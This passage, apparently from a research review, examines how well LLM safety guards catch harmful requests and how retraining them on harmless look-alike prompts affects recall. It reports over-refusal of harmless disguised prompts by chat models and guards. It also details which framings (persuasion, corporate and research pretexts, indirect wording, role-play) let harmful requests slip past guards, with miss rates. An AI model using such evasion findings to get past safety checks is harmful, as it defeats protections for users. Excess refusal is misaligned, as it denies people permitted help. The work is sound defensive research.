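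The direction from harmless requests is the more informative control. Karne rewrote 450 ordinary WildChat prompts at the same three levels, and the shift between their indirect and blunt versions worked nearly as well, even though none of the prompts is harmful. Similarly, Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of a held-out set of harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% after an indirect rewrite. Directness appears to act as a shortcut that raises the harm score whatever the request is about.

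Karne treats the experiment as consistent with this account but not as proof of it. The experiment tested one guard and one method of finding a direction, and other directions that Karne did not remove may also carry information about harm.

### Which framings have figures of their own

Karne's indirect versions of harmful requests include hypotheticals, fictional set-ups, third parties and pretexts, but the results don't separate them. The 4% to 55% recall on these requests therefore doesn't show how well guards catch fictional, educational or professional framing. Other tests come closer to measuring recall on individual framings.

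The clearest figures are for persuasion. SORRY-Bench, a public test set, includes versions of harmful requests that appeal to logic, evidence, authority or expert opinion, or that misrepresent the facts. Many educational and professional framings work similarly, by supplying a legitimate-sounding reason. At the threshold that flags 1% of WildChat, Qwen3Guard caught 8% of these persuasive requests, compared with an average of 68% of harmful requests across three sets made up largely of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

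Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Llama Guard 3 on 750 of the persuasion-framed requests and on their plain originals. Of the requests the guard flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% when the framing was added. Because the underlying request is the same in both versions, this is the best available measure of how framing alone affects whether a guard flags a request.

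Persuasive framing barely reduced the guard's ability to rank harmful requests above ordinary harmless prompts, with AUC falling by at most 0.03. AUC fell by 0.29 between Karne's blunt and indirect wordings. Persuasion seems to push the scores of harmful requests below the threshold while leaving most of them above those of ordinary harmless prompts, whereas indirect wording mixes the two groups. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the threshold is the weak point under persuasion. But when they set it to flag about 1% of plain harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of harmless prompts with jailbreak wrapping or alarming words. They had no harmless requests with persuasive framing, so the FPR for that framing is unknown.

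Mishra and colleagues tested guards on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in similar jailbreak disguises. Llama Guard 3 passed 43% of the harmful requests and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. These two error rates add up to 0.50, where a guard that flags at random would score 1. They also tested Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a chat model's activations with its averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Across 15 chat models, its two error rates added up to between 0.78 and 0.96. On Gemma-3-12B it passed only 11% of the harmful requests but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. On Qwen3-32B it flagged 3% of the harmless requests but passed 80% of the harmful ones.

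In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten open guards at their default settings on 145 newly written prompts, nearly all of which the guards were supposed to block. The average miss rate was 87.3% on 28 prompts with corporate framing and 73.8% on 47 with research framing. On plain requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, it ranged from 7.8% to 24.4% depending on the category.

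The corporate result is worse than the miss rate suggests, because some outputs apparently could not be read as verdicts. Young's error rate of 96.8% implies that the ten guards together produced about nine correct flags in 280 attempts. About seven of those came from Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard that handled only 64% of harmless prompts correctly.

However, these figures deserve less weight than the persuasion results. Young wrote the prompts in styles expected to succeed and did not test plain versions of the same requests, so we can't tell the effect of the framing from the effect of the content. At least one published example, a question about which measures protect against social engineering, would be harmless under many policies. With 28 prompts, the corporate figure could also shift by up to about 12 percentage points depending on which ones Young happened to write.

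Differences in accuracy between Young's two prompt sets can also reflect their different shares of harmless prompts. The public set had 500 harmless prompts out of 1,300, and the new set had only 10 out of 145, so a guard that passes nearly everything would be less accurate on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Young's counts imply that its recall also fell, from about 90% to about a third. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the counts imply that its recall was between a fifth and a quarter on both sets.

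| Wording or framing | Guards and setting | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests with the same wording or framing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording, answered requests | Four guards, 1% of WildChat flagged (Karne) | 4% to 55% | 0.6% (Qwen3Guard only) |
| Persuasion | Qwen3Guard, 1% of WildChat flagged (Karne) | 8% | No figure |
| Persuasion | Llama Guard 3, own verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 11% of those flagged in plain wording | No figure |
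| Mixed jailbreak disguises | Llama Guard 3, own verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 57% | 7% |
| Research | Ten guards, default settings (Young) | About 23% | No figure |
| Corporate | Ten guards, default settings (Young) | About 3% | No figure |
| Teaching | None | No figure | No figure |
| Fiction | None | No figure | No figure |

### Teaching and fiction

There is little evidence on educational framing beyond a single case in *Safety Context Injection* (2026). A Qwen guard labelled a request about identity theft safe because it was framed as educational. In that system the chat model receives the guard's report as context, and the mistaken report made it more cooperative. A wrong "safe" verdict can therefore be worse than having no guard, at least where the chat model sees the verdict.

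*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports recall for education, law and finance, but these are subject areas, not framings. Its education items cover topics such as cheating and student privacy, regardless of who is asking. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 19% of the unsafe items in education and 49% in law, while WildGuard caught 65% and 64%. Low recall here may only mean that a guard's training did not cover a profession's rules, so these numbers can't substitute for the missing recall figures on requests framed as coming from teachers or lawyers.

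*GLiGuard* lists missed harmful requests set inside long stories or role-play personas, and suggests that the narrative's length dilutes the signs of harm. *YouthSafe* (2025), which tests a guard for young users' conversations, describes the opposite error, in which the guard flagged harmless role-play because the dialogue mentioned murder and victims. Neither paper reports how often guards make these errors on fiction. Young names fictional scenarios as a common disguise but reports no separate result for them. However, role-play jailbreaks and research-framed requests made up most of the 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong.

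Role-play may affect guards differently from indirect wording. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, in chat models from three families, role-play could turn a refusal into an answer while the model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from matched harmless ones. By contrast, softer wording in Karne's experiment weakened the signs of harm inside the chat model. If guards resemble chat models in this respect, they may catch a plainly stated request inside a story more easily than an indirect one, but this is a guess until somebody measures it on guards.

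Role-play may also lead to fewer harmful answers than persuasion. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a chat model with no system prompt complied with 16.1% of SORRY-Bench's role-play requests, compared with 30.8% to 59.3% for the five kinds of persuasion. If a guard in front of that model missed a persuasion-framed request, the model would be roughly two to four times as likely to answer it as it would a missed role-play request. Karne ran guards on SORRY-Bench too, but published no separate recall for its role-play requests.

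## A direct test: adding safe look-alike prompts to a guard's training

The recall figures so far are for guards as their developers released them. Karne also retrained one of these guards, Qwen3Guard, on several mixes of data. Two pairs of the retrained versions differ mainly in whether their safe examples include 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench. Adding those prompts slightly reduced false flags on harmless requests with alarming words. It also removed nearly all of the guard's recall on persuasion-framed requests and, in one pair, on indirectly worded ones.

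### How the experiment worked

Karne split the 647 harmful requests described earlier into 450 for training and 197 for testing. Each request has an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The paper calls these three versions a ladder and keeps them on the same side of the split. Each retrained guard started from the released 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and made one pass over its training rows using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

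Each version of the guard was trained on equal numbers of unsafe and safe examples, and the shorter list was repeated until it matched the longer one. So any loss of recall can't be explained by a surplus of safe examples, which made the guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* more permissive.

Every version also got a new threshold, set to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. If training had only lowered all of a guard's scores by the same amount, its threshold would have dropped by that amount too, and recall would have stayed the same. So a fall in recall here means that the guard has become worse at separating those harmful requests from ordinary traffic. The versions' flag rates match only approximately. On another 2,000 WildChat prompts, they ranged from 0.4% to 1.4%, and the untouched guard had the highest rate, which makes its recall look slightly better relative to the others.

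The held-out test uses the 105 of 197 test requests that the chat model Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The experiment also uses 24 external sets of harmful prompts. Twenty-one come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which collects ten requests in each of 44 categories and rewords all 440 in 20 ways. Five of the rewordings are the persuasive ones discussed earlier, which are the closest in the experiment to educational and professional framing. The other three sets form an adversarial group, with disguised requests from WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest and harmful prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne removed any external prompt that nearly duplicated a training text.

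For false positives, the experiment used the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and indirect rewrites of the 2,000 WildChat prompts.

| Version of Qwen3Guard | Held-out recall | Persuasion recall | Adversarial recall | Recall, all 24 external sets | FPR, XSTest | FPR, indirect harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 23.8% | 8.1% | 68.2% | 44.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Original requests | 42.2% | 11.6% | 56.5% | 46.1% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
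| Original requests plus OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 33.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmful ladders only | 97.8% | 58.3% | 77.2% | 64.0% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| Ladders on both sides | 88.9% | 36.1% | 69.3% | 55.3% | 9.4% | 1.1% |
| Ladders on both sides plus OR-Bench | 91.4% | 3.5% | 43.8% | 44.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Matched negatives with distillation | 87.6% | 23.4% | 74.4% | 52.4% | 4.8% | 1.1% |

(For ladders plus OR-Bench, the paper's table of confidence intervals gives the last figure as 1.6%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

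### OR-Bench prompts added to ordinary training data

The simplest retrained version was trained on the 450 harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 ordinary WildChat prompts. Its held-out recall rose from 23.8% to 42.2%, but its FPR on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7%, or from 1 to about 34 of every 250 safe prompts. Karne attributes the higher FPR to the absence of alarming words in the safe rows, which led the guard to treat the words themselves as evidence of harm. The released guard had been trained on more than 1.19 million examples, including some paired to prevent this mistake, but fine-tuning on a few thousand rows reintroduced it.

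So the retraining caused the false flags that the OR-Bench prompts were meant to fix. A developer whose guard has always flagged too much might gain more from safe look-alike prompts than this experiment suggests.

With the OR-Bench prompts added, the guard flagged about 24 XSTest prompts instead of 34, but it caught about 4 of the 105 held-out requests instead of 44, and none of the persuasion-framed requests. It did worse than the untouched guard on every set of harmful prompts in the table. Gemma refused 88 of the test requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. Karne found that the guard trained on original requests let 57% of these through in a version that Gemma answered, while the guard with OR-Bench prompts added let 98.5% through.

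The loss in recall is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for held-out recall is 34% to 51% without the OR-Bench prompts and 1% to 7% with them. The reduction in XSTest FPR is less certain because the intervals overlap: 9.7% to 17.7% without the prompts and 6.5% to 13.0% with them.

Training changed the guard's activations as well as its verdicts. Karne measured how far requests lie along the guard's harm direction, in units of the spread among ordinary harmless prompts. Indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered averaged 2.2 units in the untouched guard, 3.9 after training on original requests, and 1.0 when the training also included OR-Bench prompts. These measurements come from one seed and combine held-out requests with ones the guard trained on, but they agree with the recall figures.

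The 1,350 safe look-alikes helped so little on XSTest because XSTest puts alarming words in plain questions, whereas OR-Bench prompts tend to be worded more softly. One is about motorcycle tricks that could cause serious injury if done badly, and several examples that Cui and colleagues gave their rewriting model attach an innocent purpose to a risky request. Training on such prompts teaches a guard that cautious, roundabout wording near a dangerous topic is safe, but gives it little evidence about alarming words in plain sentences.

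Karne explains the lost recall in much the same way. OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests on the edge of harm, all labelled safe. Persuasion and jailbreak prompts are written in a similar style, so the guard learns to give that style less weight as a sign of harm, even when the request is harmful. As in the likelihood-ratio example, such one-sided evidence would be expected to lower recall. The styles are only partly alike, because Cui and colleagues told their model to avoid fictional and theoretical styles. Both kinds of text probably share soft wording and a respectable-sounding purpose, but the experiment did not vary these separately.

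### Why a held-out test can hide the loss

Karne next trained the guard on all three wordings of each of the 450 original harmful requests. Held-out recall reached 97.8%. But the guard now flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, the reverse of the OR-Bench mistake, because it had seen indirect wording only in prompts labeled unsafe.

The next version replaced the ordinary safe prompts with 450 WildChat prompts that a language model had rewritten at the same three levels of directness as the harmful requests. The FPR on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%. Recall also fell compared with the version that flagged too much, by 9 percentage points on the held-out requests and 22 on the persuasion sets, but it was still much higher than the untouched guard's on both tests.

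Adding OR-Bench prompts to this version cut persuasion recall from 36.1% to 3.5% and adversarial recall from 69.3% to 43.8%. Held-out recall went from 88.9% to 91.4%, a change well within the margin of error, and the XSTest FPR fell by a point. A developer who looked only at held-out recall and the XSTest FPR would probably keep the new version.

The guard kept its recall on the held-out requests because they resemble the training ladders. The same language model wrote most of both, from the same instructions, starting from requests in the same three public sets. For held-out requests in indirect wording, the training data has 450 harmful examples in that style to offset the OR-Bench prompts. It has no harmful examples with persuasive framing or jailbreak disguises. For those, the closest training examples may well be the OR-Bench prompts, which are all labelled safe.

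The version trained on original requests lacked this protection. Only a handful of its harmful rows were indirect, so almost nothing in its training countered the effect of the OR-Bench prompts on the held-out requests, and recall collapsed there too. Harmful examples seem to protect recall on text like themselves, and much less on other text. Developers therefore can't rely on the common practice of splitting one dataset into training and test halves to reveal this kind of loss.

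An average over many external sets can also hide the loss of recall. Average recall across all 24 sets was 44.1% for the guard trained on ladders plus OR-Bench and 44.2% for the untouched guard, but the trained guard's adversarial recall was 24 points lower. If the average weights every set equally, recall on the 16 sets outside the persuasion and adversarial groups rose from 51% to about 57%. Those sets are mostly translations, ciphers, and requests with changed spelling, dialect or vocabulary.

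By the same arithmetic, the eight persuasion and adversarial sets account for roughly nine-tenths of the fall in overall average recall when the OR-Bench prompts were added to the two-sided ladders. Recall on the other 16 sets fell only from about 59% to 57%. With the original requests, the loss was more widespread, and recall on those 16 sets fell from about 55% to 45%.

None of these results isolates fiction, so the experiment supports a warning about persuasive framing much more strongly than one about stories.

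### A higher threshold would have cost less

Karne also tested three of the versions at other thresholds, so we can compare OR-Bench training with the simplest alternative, which is to raise the threshold and leave the training unchanged. For the guard with two-sided ladders, the developer could have raised the threshold until the guard flagged 0.5% of WildChat prompts instead of 1%.

| | Held-out recall | Recall, all 24 external sets | FPR, XSTest | FPR, WildChat (nominal) |
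|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided ladders | 89% | 55% | 9.4% | 1% |
| The same with OR-Bench added | 91% | 44% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Two-sided ladders, higher threshold | 81% | 47% | 5.8% | 0.5% |

The higher threshold removes more false flags on XSTest than look-alike training does, halves those on ordinary traffic and keeps slightly more external recall. It loses recall on the held-out requests, where the developer would notice. This is a single comparison, and the paper reports no persuasion figure at the higher threshold, so it can't show whether that group would have done better. Still, in this comparison look-alike training gave a worse trade-off than raising the threshold, which doesn't change how well the guard ranks requests.

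### Safe examples matched to the false flags

The last version in the main table was trained on safe examples that target the actual fault. Karne used a language model to produce 450 harmless requests whose plain wording contains an alarming word, then rewrote each at the three levels of directness. These matched negatives include alarming words under the safe label without tying that label to one style. Several intermediate versions, all trained on the same harmful ladders, show which parts of the recipe mattered.

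| Safe side of the training data | Held-out recall | Recall, all 24 external sets | FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders of ordinary prompts | 88.9% | 55.3% | 9.4% |
| Ladders of prompts with alarming words | 40.0% | 18.0% | 0.3% |
| Both | 90.2% | 53.1% | 6.8% |
| Both, with 1,500 alarming-word prompts instead of 450 | 87.6% | 50.6% | 6.7% |
| Both, with a distillation term | 87.6% | 52.4% | 4.8% |

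The version whose only safe training examples were harmless prompts with alarming words has the lowest XSTest FPR in the experiment and by far the worst external recall. Its training data contained no ordinary harmless text, and it gave between 7% and 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a harm score close to 1. To flag only 1% of them, its threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and many harmful requests scored below that. At the old threshold, the guard would instead have blocked a large share of normal traffic.

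An earlier round had a similar result. Karne took the ordinary safe prompts from OpenAssistant, another public collection, but still set thresholds on WildChat. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and the version trained on original requests did worse than the untouched guard. The safe training examples apparently need to include the kind of traffic the developer will use to set the threshold.

With both kinds of safe ladder, recall recovered and the XSTest FPR was 6.8%. More than tripling the number of prompts with alarming words did not lower the FPR further. The distillation term, which uses the untouched guard's verdicts as a reference, lowered it to 4.8%.

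For each training row, ordinary fine-tuning penalises the guard by −log s(label), where s(label) is the probability that it gives to the correct verdict. On harmless rows, the distillation term adds

w × Σ s(k) × log[s(k) / t(k)],

where k runs over Qwen3Guard's three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe), s(k) is the probability from the guard in training, t(k) is the probability from the untouched guard, and w is a weight, set to 1. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they move apart.

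Two invented prompts show the effect of the distillation term, leaving out the controversial verdict for simplicity. Suppose the untouched guard gave a harmless prompt a 99.9% probability of being safe, and training on harmful text has lowered that to 80%. The penalty is 0.22 under ordinary fine-tuning and about 1.1 with the distillation term, so the term pushes the guard back towards its old verdict much more strongly. Now suppose the untouched guard gave another harmless prompt only a 90% probability of being safe. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability towards 100%, but with the distillation term the penalty is smallest at about 96%. The term therefore also limits how far a harmless example can train the guard to ignore the features that lowered its original rating, which may be why adversarial recall held up.

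The exact weight seems to matter little. Across weights from 0.3 to 10, the XSTest FPR stayed between 3.6% and 4.4% and recall moved by at most four points. (The main result of 4.8%, at a weight of 1, falls just outside that range, perhaps because the sweep used fewer seeds.)

Compared with two-sided ladders alone, the full recipe halved the XSTest FPR and raised adversarial recall from 69.3% to 74.4%, but persuasion recall fell from 36.1% to 23.4%. The paper gives no persuasion figures for the intermediate versions, so it is unclear whether the matched negatives or the distillation term caused the fall. After the full recipe, the guard still flagged about 12 XSTest prompts, compared with one for the untouched guard.

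Part of the lost recall may be due to the choice of threshold. At the threshold that flags 2% of WildChat, the full recipe flags 8.6% of XSTest and catches 60% of the external prompts. At the threshold that flags 1% of WildChat, two-sided ladders alone flag 9.4% of XSTest and catch 55% of the external prompts. The full recipe therefore catches more at a similar rate of false flags on XSTest, but with twice as many false flags on ordinary traffic.

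### Other explanations for the lost recall

The versions with OR-Bench prompts trained on 5,400 rows, twice as many as the versions without them, and took twice as many training steps. Longer training on a narrow set of harmful requests could by itself lower a guard's external recall, but it does not explain the result for the two-sided ladders. The version with both kinds of safe ladder and no distillation also trained on 5,400 rows, and its external recall was 53.1%, compared with 44.1% for the version with OR-Bench prompts, with a clear gap between the confidence intervals.

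There is no such control for the original requests. The 450 harmful requests had to appear six times each instead of three to match the 2,700 safe rows, and that repetition may have narrowed what the guard flags as harmful. Repetition is unlikely to account for a fall from 42.2% to 3.5%, but it makes the size of that fall a less reliable measure of the look-alikes' effect.

A more serious doubt is whether the labels are correct. If many OR-Bench prompts are harmful, the guard lost recall because it was trained on harmful requests labeled safe, and the result would tell us more about label errors than about style. Cui and colleagues filtered their prompts by a majority vote of three language models. In their worked example, about 1.8% of the prompts left after filtering are toxic. However, a prompt that failed the vote could still be included if another model's answer to it looked safe.

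Human raters disagreed with the labels far more often. In *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 volunteers judged a tenth of OR-Bench's hard subset and classed about half of the supposedly safe prompts as toxic. On average, 53% of raters called an OR-Bench prompt toxic, compared with 17% for a safe prompt from XSTest. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports many mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench, but the two papers share two authors, so its finding is only partly independent.

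These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The hard subset consists of prompts that at least three strong chat models refused, and models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt that got past the filter than a harmless one. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may contain toxic or debatable prompts. The volunteers also answered a broader question, since many people might consider a request to describe a bigoted viewpoint toxic even if it doesn't seek harmful help. The raters split fairly evenly on nearly a third of the prompts.

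How much this matters depends on which OR-Bench prompts went into the training data, and Karne does not say. The 1,350 negatives outnumber the roughly 1,000 prompts in the hard subset, so unless some were repeats, at least a few hundred came from the larger collection. If the error rate were 1.8%, about 24 of the 1,350 would be harmful, and if it were one half, nearly 700 would be, enough to explain much of the loss directly. Retraining on a hand-checked sample would settle this, but none of the versions was trained on one. Either way, the warning applies to developers who use OR-Bench as published.

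The external tests also have label problems, though these probably matter less. Xie and colleagues include requests for legal advice, which most chat models answer and which the Qwen3Guard policy does not list as unsafe. Such items lower every version's recall, and a guard that stopped flagging them would arguably have improved. But they are a small part of the 44 categories, so they cannot explain why nearly all flags on persuasion-framed requests disappeared.

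The experiment also tested only one source of look-alikes, in one amount. One language model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote all the OR-Bench prompts, and the guard may have learned to treat polished machine-written prose in general as safe. Much of the adversarial test text is also machine-written. Separate results for ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users, would help to test this, but the paper reports only the average for the adversarial group. OR-Bench prompts made up half of the safe rows. A few dozen might have removed some false flags without teaching the guard to treat their style as a sign of safety.

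Karne repeated part of the experiment on Llama Guard 3, where fine-tuning had larger side effects. Training on the original requests raised the FPR on XSTest from 1.6% to 37.3%. Harmful ladders alone raised held-out recall from 4.8% to 99.0% but made the guard flag 38.3% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding safe ladders cut that to 1.3%. Matched negatives with distillation then lowered the XSTest FPR from 29.6% to 13.3%. They also raised external recall from 44.0% to 47.5%, which they had not done on Qwen3Guard. The paper presents its fine-tuning results as also holding for Llama Guard 3, but the repeat did not include either version with OR-Bench prompts, so the evidence that those prompts destroy recall comes only from Qwen3Guard.

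## Other training experiments, including those in which detection held up

Karne's OR-Bench result is the worst case on record. In other experiments that added harmless prompts resembling harmful ones to the training data, recall usually fell by a few percentage points, and in some it rose. However, these experiments trained either chat models or prompt-injection guards, and most tested on harmful prompts much like those in the training data.

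### Look-alikes for prompt-injection guards

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injection. The training set had 27,093 examples, slightly more than half of them attacks. They then repeated the training with 419 extra harmless prompts that discuss security without trying to redirect a model, and changed nothing else. They trained each version five times with different random seeds.

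The test for false flags used 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Of these, 600 were written for the benchmark to fixed guidelines, in eight families that include security education, red-team work and fiction or role-play. The other 872 were chosen by topic from public collections and are mostly real chatbot conversations. Label errors are unlikely to matter much, since an audit of 200 prompts confirmed 197 as harmless and a second annotator, working blind, agreed on all but one.

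| | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, purpose-written look-alikes | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, look-alikes from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, specialist domains | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The extra prompts almost eliminated false flags on text written in their own style. They did not reduce DeBERTa's false flags on text from other sources, and DistilBERT's improvement there could be chance (p = 0.13 across the five seeds). Adding 100, 200 or 300 prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference on the public prompts. A developer who wrote both the training and test look-alikes would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

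After training, the guards missed hardly any more attacks on the ordinary test set. A fall in false flags could offset a loss of recall in F1, but DeBERTa had so few false flags on that set that its recall can have dropped by about one point at most.

The results on specialist domains are less clear, because F1 fell for both models and Shire and Kim do not report whether missed attacks or false flags caused the drop. This test set has 1,000 harmless texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, and 1,000 attacks that GPT-4o-mini phrased in the vocabulary of those fields. DistilBERT's results by domain before the change imply a recall of about 86% and an FPR of about 7%, so either a 4-point fall in recall or a 6-point rise in FPR would explain its whole drop in F1. For DeBERTa, a change of two to three points in either measure would be enough. Lost recall seems more likely, because all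 the added examples were harmless, but the drop in F1 is only slightly larger than the normal variation between seeds.

Framing was also linked to false flags on this benchmark. Among the public prompts, Shire and Kim tagged those that assign the model a persona, set up an imagined scenario or tell it to run something. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 59% of these harmless prompts and 25% of the rest. It also caught all 200 role-play attacks in another test set, in every run. The guard apparently treated role-play as a sign of attack, a shortcut that training on look-alikes should weaken. The most important figure here is its recall on role-play attacks after retraining, but the published comparison does not break recall down by type of attack.

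### Whether InjecGuard's gains were free

Li and Liu's 2024 training method, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", generates harmless sentences around tokens that a trained guard wrongly flags, then retrains the guard from scratch with those sentences added. Newer guards outperform the resulting guard, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), but the paper is still useful because it tests the training steps separately.

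The false-positive rates below come from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. Recall is the average over attacks from two public test sets, PINT and BIPIA.

| Training | FPR, NotInject | Recall, attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| Basic data and generated harmless sentences | 10.6% | 71.6% |
| Basic data and extra attacks | 35.7% | 76.0% |
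| Extra attacks, then fine-tuning on the generated sentences | 31.9% | about 74.8% |
| Extra attacks and generated sentences, from scratch | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Extra attacks and an earlier shortcut-removal method | 13.3% | 65.5% |

(The paper's average accuracy implies the 74.8% figure.)

The 435 extra attacks, hidden in formats such as emails, web pages and spreadsheets, raised recall by 6 points but also raised the false positive rate by 11 points. Adding the generated sentences then removed about two-thirds of the false flags and raised recall slightly, so "for free" is accurate on this comparison.

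The earlier shortcut-removal method reached almost the same FPR but lost 10 points of recall, so methods that remove the same false flags can differ greatly in how much recall they lose. Fine-tuning the existing guard on the generated sentences had much less effect than retraining from scratch, which is discouraging for developers adapting a released guard without its original data.

Li and Liu also varied the number of generated sentences, and here the method stops being free.

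| Generated sentences | FPR, NotInject | Recall, attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Increasing the number of sentences from 500 to 2,000 cut the FPR by 18 points and recall by more than 9. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy, but they computed that average on the same test sets they used for their main results. They give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so the 1.4-point gain in recall at 1,000 sentences could easily be noise, though the larger loss at 2,000 is less likely to be.

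The fall in false flags on NotInject probably also overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the training sentences from the same instructions, though the two word lists came from different procedures. The benefit was again smaller on look-alikes from another source. On PINT's own hard negatives, the FPR fell from 12.1% to 8.9%, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with about two-thirds on NotInject.

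### Harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguise

Neither of these experiments added harmful examples to match the new harmless ones. The WildGuard and WildJailbreak developers did, using a procedure introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They took real chatbot conversations that a moderation service had flagged and had GPT-4 separate each underlying request from the tactics that disguised it. This gave about 105,000 instances of tactics, which they grouped into 5,700 clusters. To make a new training prompt, a language model rewrites a direct request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

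They applied this rewriting to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so role-play, for instance, appears under both labels. According to Rao and colleagues, WildGuard's training data includes 15,778 disguised harmful prompts and 15,750 disguised harmless ones. Its direct prompts are much less balanced, with 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless.

Rao and colleagues tested the value of this data by leaving parts of it out. Without the disguised prompts, F1 on the disguised part of WildGuardTest fell from 85.5% to 77.1%. F1 combines precision and recall, so this drop doesn't show how much recall changed. Their HarmBench test has only harmful prompts, so precision there is always 100% and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). Calculated this way, recall on HarmBench fell from about 98% to 77% without the disguised prompts, and to 66% without the synthetic direct ones.

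So the paired data as a whole raised recall a lot. But each of these tests removed harmful and harmless prompts together, so they cannot show whether the harmless prompts lowered recall by less than the harmful prompts raised it. The results also depend on the test set. Leaving out the synthetic direct prompts made performance much worse on HarmBench but slightly improved F1 on WildGuardTest, from 88.9% to 89.8%.

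When Rao and colleagues put WildGuard around a chat model that had little resistance to jailbreaks, the share of disguised harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the model refused one of 250 disguised harmless prompts. This shows that a guard can keep both errors low on disguised requests. However, the same procedure produced the test prompts and much of WildGuard's training data. WildGuard caught 54% of Karne's indirectly worded requests, which came from a different procedure.

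*WildTeaming at Scale* isolates the effect of adding harmless training examples, though in a chat model instead of a guard. One version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on general instructions plus harmful prompts paired with refusals. A second version was trained on the same data plus harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, both direct and disguised, paired with helpful answers.

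| | Harmful prompts only | Harmless look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmless prompts refused | 54.4% | 1.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded, WildJailbreak | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, user-written jailbreak templates | 36.7% | 14.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, HarmBench | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts refused | 88.5% | 86.5% |

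This is the best evidence that look-alikes need not weaken detection. Refusals of disguised harmless prompts almost disappeared, while performance on harmful prompts from the same source fell by 1.5 points. On two outside test sets, attacks succeeded less often than before, possibly because the model could no longer rely on the disguise and had to learn more from the request itself.

The results were less favourable when the training used only direct prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to these reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 10.4% to 6.4%, but it also reduced refusals of the unsafe ones from 90.5% to 83.5%. The model wrongly refused 10 fewer safe prompts but failed to refuse 14 more unsafe ones. However, attacks from HarmBench again succeeded less often.

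In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a more tightly controlled version on two Llama 3 chat models. They first fine-tuned each model on disguised harmful prompts with safe responses. Then they repeated the training with the same harmful prompts in the same order, but added a disguised harmless prompt with a helpful answer after each one. They did this once with the half of the harmful prompts that most often defeated the model and once with a random half.

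| Model and harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, hardest half | 83.8% → 49.0% | 2.1% → 5.1% |
| 8B, random half | 78.6% → 30.0% | 3.1% → 7.9% |
| 3B, hardest half | 90.0% → 66.2% | 1.1% → 3.4% |
| 3B, random half | 91.4% → 52.4% | 0.9% → 6.8% |

Wrong refusals fell by 7 to 12 points for each one-point rise in attack success. Many developers would accept that trade-off, especially since the original models had let through 11.5% and 20.1% of the attacks. But successful attacks more than doubled in every row, so matched harmful examples kept the increase small but did not prevent it.

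Detection also worsened mainly on disguised requests. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful prompts, attack success stayed the same in three of the four comparisons and rose from zero to 1.7% in the other, so a developer who tested only blunt requests would have seen almost no change.

I expect a guard's miss rate to rise by more than these attack-success figures, because a chat model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful help.

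### Training a guard to flag more

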